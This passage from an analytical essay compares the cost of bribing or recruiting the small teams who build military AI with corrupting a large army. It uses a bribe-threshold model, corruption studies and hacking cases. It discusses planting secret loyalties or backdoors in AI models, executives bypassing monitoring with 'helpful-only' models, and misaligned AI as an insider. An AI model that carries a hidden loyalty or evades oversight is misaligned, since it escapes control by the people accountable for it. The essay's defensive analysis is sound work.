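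Under the invented figures given earlier for signers, an enemy who needs one engineer has a 17% chance of recruiting her before anyone reports him. If he needs five soldiers, his chance falls to about one in 7,800, and five soldiers would be little use to him. To win over a tenth of an army of 100,000, he would need to recruit 10,000 people, or enough officers to bring the rest along.

A foreign service can also concentrate its effort on a small team. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, spent thirteen months on one GE employee, and few officers can do such work. Suppose a service has ten such officers and each approaches five people a year. Together they would reach 0.05% of an army of about 100,000 each year, but 38% of a team of 130, and they could approach everyone on the team in under three years.

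*Corruption Lecture*, a set of MIT teaching notes by Olken, describes a model in which an official is less likely to be caught when more of his colleagues are corrupt. By the same logic, one corrupt engineer on a small team can make the next less likely to be caught. One corrupt engineer is a tenth of a team of ten, while an enemy would have to corrupt 10,000 soldiers to reach the same share of an army of 100,000.

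Many of the engineers would work for contractors and be largely outside military discipline. A soldier who deserts or disobeys an order can face a court martial, while a contractor's employee can normally resign and take what she knows to another employer. No commander oversees her life outside work, either. But stealing secrets is a crime for her too, and the American figures gave little reason to think that contractors spy more often than government staff.

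### Guarding two hundred people

Having few engineers also helps the ruler. If he spends $50 million a year on watching his forces, that comes to $250 for each of 200,000 soldiers or $250,000 for each of 200 engineers, which could pay for a full-time investigator per engineer. He can also afford to pay the engineers well, and he can reject applicants he has doubts about. If one engineer reports a recruiter, he can warn the other 199 the same day.

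Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, makes a similar argument about AI companies. He estimates that a secretly loyal model would most likely serve one of about 25 people, mainly company chiefs and senior officials, and that 500 to 2,000 technical insiders are less likely candidates. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them by name. An employer who catches a researcher planting a loyalty can also have that person prosecuted and shut out of the industry. Banerjee concedes that a foreign state is harder to punish or keep out. He also suggests that an attacker would want a test to prove that the change had worked, and that defenders might be able to use the same test to find it.

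### The price of a mercenary

A simple calculation shows how far pay and supervision can raise the bribe needed to corrupt a worker. It follows the economists Becker and Stigler, who argued in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) that an employer with some chance of catching corrupt workers can deter them by paying more than they would earn elsewhere.

Suppose an engineer cares only about money. If she takes a bribe *b*, there is a chance *q* that the authorities will catch her, confiscate it and impose a further loss *L*, which includes her future earnings and whatever she would pay to stay out of prison. She accepts only if her expected gain exceeds her expected loss:

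(1 − *q*)*b* > *qL*, which means *b* > *qL* ÷ (1 − *q*).

If *L* is $5 million, she wants at least $2.1 million when *q* is 30% and at least about $260,000 when *q* is 5%. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Chance that she is caught and punished | Loss of $1 million | Loss of $5 million | Loss of $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $51,000 | $200,000 |
| 5% | $53,000 | $260,000 | $1.1 million |
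| 30% | $430,000 | $2.1 million | $8.6 million |
| 60% | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $30 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $45 million | $180 million |

The threshold is lower if she can hide the bribe where the state cannot take it. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024), a mathematical model in which tax evaders bribe the people who judge them, assumes that an official who is caught loses his salary but keeps the bribe. An engineer who could keep the bribe would accept anything above *qL*, or $1.5 million instead of $2.1 million.

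Raising *q* from 5% to 30% multiplies the threshold by eight. To match that by raising *L* alone, the ruler would have to give each engineer about $41 million to lose. Close supervision is therefore usually the better investment, but it is practical only for a small group. Raising pay also costs less for a small group. An extra $1 million each would cost $200 million for 200 engineers and $200 billion for 200,000 soldiers.

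A high salary does not necessarily mean a high *L*. In Becker and Stigler's model, as Olken presents it, a dismissed worker loses only the difference between her wage and what she could earn elsewhere. A machine-learning engineer who earns $500,000 and could earn $450,000 at another company loses $50,000 a year. To give her more to lose, the ruler has to threaten her with prison or make sure nobody else will hire her.

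Becker and Stigler also proposed charging workers an entry fee, which would give them something to lose while keeping their total pay no higher than the market rate. Olken points out that a state holding large entry fees would be tempted to dismiss workers without cause. A pension that an engineer forfeits if caught has the same weakness under a dictator, because it gives her no reason to stay loyal if she expects him to find an excuse to cancel it anyway.

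A price of $2.1 million would deter most smugglers, but not a major state. The Russian broker that bought Peter Williams's tools advertised up to $20 million for some phone exploits. With *L* at $5 million, the ruler would have to catch 80% of corrupt engineers to raise the threshold to $20 million. Supervision is useful against a rich enemy mainly because it can stop the alteration from reaching the machines, however large the bribe.

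The engineer also acts on the risk she thinks she faces, which may differ from the real risk. If Williams had $5 million to lose, his first contract, for $240,000, was worth signing only if he thought the chance of being caught was below about 5%. He could read his company's security logs, so he may have thought the chance was even lower.

### What happens when somebody checks

Corrupt officials respond to supervision, but less than this formula might suggest. In an Indonesian experiment described in his notes, Olken raised the chance of a government audit of village road projects from 4% to 100%, and the share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%.

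Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of their findings were procedural, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. For the formula to work, *q* has to be the chance of punishment, not just of suspicion. Someone who trains AI models may be much more likely to be suspected than punished, because a backdoor can look like an accident of training. A ruler who doesn't need proof can punish on suspicion, but then honest engineers face the same risk and have less reason to stay honest.

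The audits did not cover the villages' hiring, and officials' relatives got more of the jobs. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) describes similar adjustments in other studies. Corruption responds to incentives, but the effect of a new policy often fades as officials find ways around it. An engineer who knows that colleagues check her training data might sell her login instead.

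The evidence on pay is weaker, and *Corruption and Government Salaries* describes the research as conflicting. In one of the more informative studies, the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky examined a crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires hospitals that began in 1996. The prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by 14.6% while monitoring was intense, and were still 9.7% below their old level after it eased. Hospitals that paid their purchasing officers well got lower prices than other hospitals only after monitoring eased. When the economists ignored the changes in monitoring, pay seemed to make no difference. This is a single study, but it fits the theory that good pay deters corruption only if officials run some risk of losing that pay.

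Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014), in *Corruption Dynamics: The Golden Goose Effect*, found that officials in an Indian employment programme stole less from one type of project when there was more to steal from another, apparently because they wanted to keep the jobs that gave them access to both. An insider who is regularly paid for leaks might likewise refuse to alter the machines, since an investigation could end the payments.

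All these officials were stealing or overpaying during routine work. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with people asked to sabotage a weapon, who may think about the risk differently.

### People who would do it for nothing

The threshold says little about volunteers moved by grievance or loyalty. Suppose the betrayal itself is worth *G* to an engineer, whether or not she is caught. She now accepts if

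*b* > (*qL* − *G*) ÷ (1 − *q*).

With *L* at $5 million and *q* at 30%, *qL* is $1.5 million. An engineer who values revenge on her employer or harm to the regime at more than that will act without a bribe. For an honest engineer, *G* is negative. If she would need $10 million just to overcome her conscience, her threshold rises to about $16 million, and many people would refuse any sum.

Few of the recent spies in Herbig's study acted only for money, but money was one motive for more than half, so the simple formula is somewhat relevant to most of them.

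The ruler's precautions can also increase *G* or reduce *L*. Constant surveillance may give an engineer a new grievance. Dismissing her leaves her with less to lose, as it did John Rowe. An engineer who expects arrest in the next purge may feel she has little left to protect.

A hostile volunteer is the worst case for a small workforce. An army of 100,000 can contain many soldiers who hate the ruler but still obey him, because each of them can do little alone. Among the engineers, one such person may be enough to subvert the system. Careful selection helps only if the ruler can recognise that person, and Adolf Tolkachev's institute failed to recognise him. Supervising the work and dividing it among several engineers still help, because they can stop an engineer from altering the system whatever the motive.

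### Breaking in instead

An enemy may not need to recruit anyone. No evidence has emerged that an employee helped the hackers who altered SolarWinds' software. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which was inside the company's network as early as January 2019. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the altered update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The hackers chose fewer than 100 of those customers to exploit, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*, which also says the attack compromised nine federal agencies.

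In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the American commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry, found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and had meant to retire it in 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the hackers reach essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

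That key signed the digital tokens that let people into their email. It did not sign software updates, but a stolen update key would be just as useful. The board also found that Microsoft had not noticed the theft. The State Department noticed it, using a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service.

Microsoft does not know how the hackers got the key, so the case does not prove that they acted without an insider. One of the 46 hypotheses it investigated was that an insider stole the key while it was being created. According to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024), Microsoft's leading theory is that mistakes let the key leave the secure signing system and that the hackers then found it through an engineer's compromised account. If so, they used the engineer's access without needing the engineer's consent.

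These cases weaken the prediction that enemies will turn to bribery, though engineers may be the target either way. Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of altering the machines by hacking and an independent 1% chance of doing it by bribing an engineer, for a total risk of 10.9%. The ruler should secure his computers first, because stopping all hacking would reduce the risk to 1%, while making every engineer incorruptible would reduce it only to 10%.

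As he does so, however, bribery becomes relatively more attractive to the enemy. An insider is especially valuable when the machines are on a separate network or when the attacker needs to know how the developer filters its data. Both known attacks were for espionage, and the hackers could see at once whether they had succeeded. That is harder to see with a hidden change to a model. IAPS rates states as the most likely to attack a model's integrity and insiders as moderately likely, but notes that the categories overlap when a foreign intelligence service recruits staff.

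### When the insider is in charge

A ruler could guard his engineers well and still lose control of the machines to the engineers' boss. IAPS points out that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Banerjee adds that AI will probably take over these leaders' jobs later than most others, so they will keep their access longer.

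IAPS cites the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as warnings about unaccountable executives. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because millions of its diesel cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. People inside the company kept the software secret for years, until researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. The engineers were working for their own company, and no foreign power had to bribe them.

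An executive may have an enormous *L* in the bribery formula, but he can also lower *q*. If he would lose $1 billion and thinks the chance of exposure is 1%, his threshold is about $10 million. A foreign state could offer him much more than that without paying cash, for instance by opening its market to his company. He also doesn't need an offer if he wants power for himself.

An executive still needs people to carry out the change, at least for now, and any of them might refuse or go to the authorities. But he needs far fewer than a general does, perhaps only a few engineers who do not ask why he wants an extra stage of training.

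Forethought recommends security that protects even against senior executives, and recommends that governments ensure no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Someone outside the company would have to enforce such rules, because an executive who can override a control can often abolish it. If the head of state is the danger, the enforcer also has to be independent of him.

The risk from leaders therefore suggests that a ruler who spends everything on watching junior staff may be watching the wrong people, but it doesn't show that engineers are hard to bribe. Banerjee also expects several foreign states to have insiders at leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. He gives no cases to support this, but an intelligence service patient enough to place insiders that early would have good reason to cultivate people likely to be promoted.

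### Fewer engineers, each able to do more

AI may replace many of the engineers too. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to rate the work for the second. Neither shows that Anthropic employs fewer engineers, or that arms manufacturers work the same way.

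If companies did cut staff, a foreign intelligence service would have fewer people to approach but no reason to make fewer approaches. The team of 130 had a 13% chance of containing a spy over 20 years if engineers turned at a hundred times the known rate. With a team of 26 and the same rate per person, the chance would fall to about 3%. But if the service made as many approaches as before, each engineer would receive five times as many, and the chance would return to 13% if each approach was as likely to succeed.

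Each remaining engineer could also do more alone. Banerjee thinks training a secret loyalty into a model will probably be too difficult for one researcher without a lot of help from AI. He expects an attacker to get access to a company's automated AI researcher and tell it to do the work. A bribed engineer would then not need accomplices with skills she lacks, any of whom might report her.

Banerjee argues, however, that the engineer would have to give the AI specific instructions in something close to ordinary language, so her employer could look for them in the chat logs. This is easier than inspecting the weights of a finished model. The AI might also refuse. Forethought recommends rules under which AI research systems refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security. Under such rules, these systems would have some of the power to disobey that human enforcers once had.

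These safeguards would probably work better against a junior engineer than against her superiors. According to Banerjee, senior executives and technical leads can use "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals, and can bypass monitoring. The company would need to store their chat logs where they could not edit them, and have someone independent read the logs.

People who no longer write the software may still approve it. If Claude writes 80% of a company's code and people write as much as they did before, they have five times as much code to review. A bribed reviewer could approve a harmful change and blame the workload for missing it. Another AI could check the reviewer's decisions, but then an enemy would want to recruit or bribe whoever sets up that AI.

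An AI model that replaces engineers is also a kind of insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that models inside agencies and contractors can have access to classified information, secure networks and cleared staff. An enemy could bribe the person who writes such a model's instructions. If one model does the work of a hundred engineers, that person may have as much access as all of them had together.

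Automation removes some targets and makes the remaining ones more valuable. The ruler benefits only if he spends part of what he saves on guarding the people who remain, and if he can get some of them to check the others. If only one engineer remained, he would have only her to guard, but no colleague could tell him what she was doing.

### Recruiters with AI

Foreign services can also use AI to read thousands of technical papers and job profiles, find people with useful access, and write to them fluently in any language. An AI could probably have written the first messages that the sailor Jinchao Wei received from his Chinese recruiter.

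In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of influence than changes in stated opinion, but the study did not test recruitment for espionage or sabotage. A donation is legal, and the donor doesn't have to hide it from an employer. An engineer who agrees to alter a weapon risks prison, and she may have months in which to change her mind or report the recruiter.

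AI would let an intelligence service keep up hundreds of online friendships at once. This would help more against a workforce of 39,000 than against a team of 130, which ten human officers could cover in a few years. Engineers on a small team who received similar messages might also compare them. With a small team, the service might do better to have AI study a few engineers closely and help a human officer decide what to offer each one.

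Security officers could use the same technology to pose as foreign buyers, as the FBI did with Brian Orr and John Rowe. If engineers knew that many approaches were tests, they would have good reason to report every one, including the real ones. Constant testing might make them resent their employer, and false reports would take up investigators' time. But an engineer who wanted to sell her access would find it harder to trust any buyer, especially one she knew only through messages.
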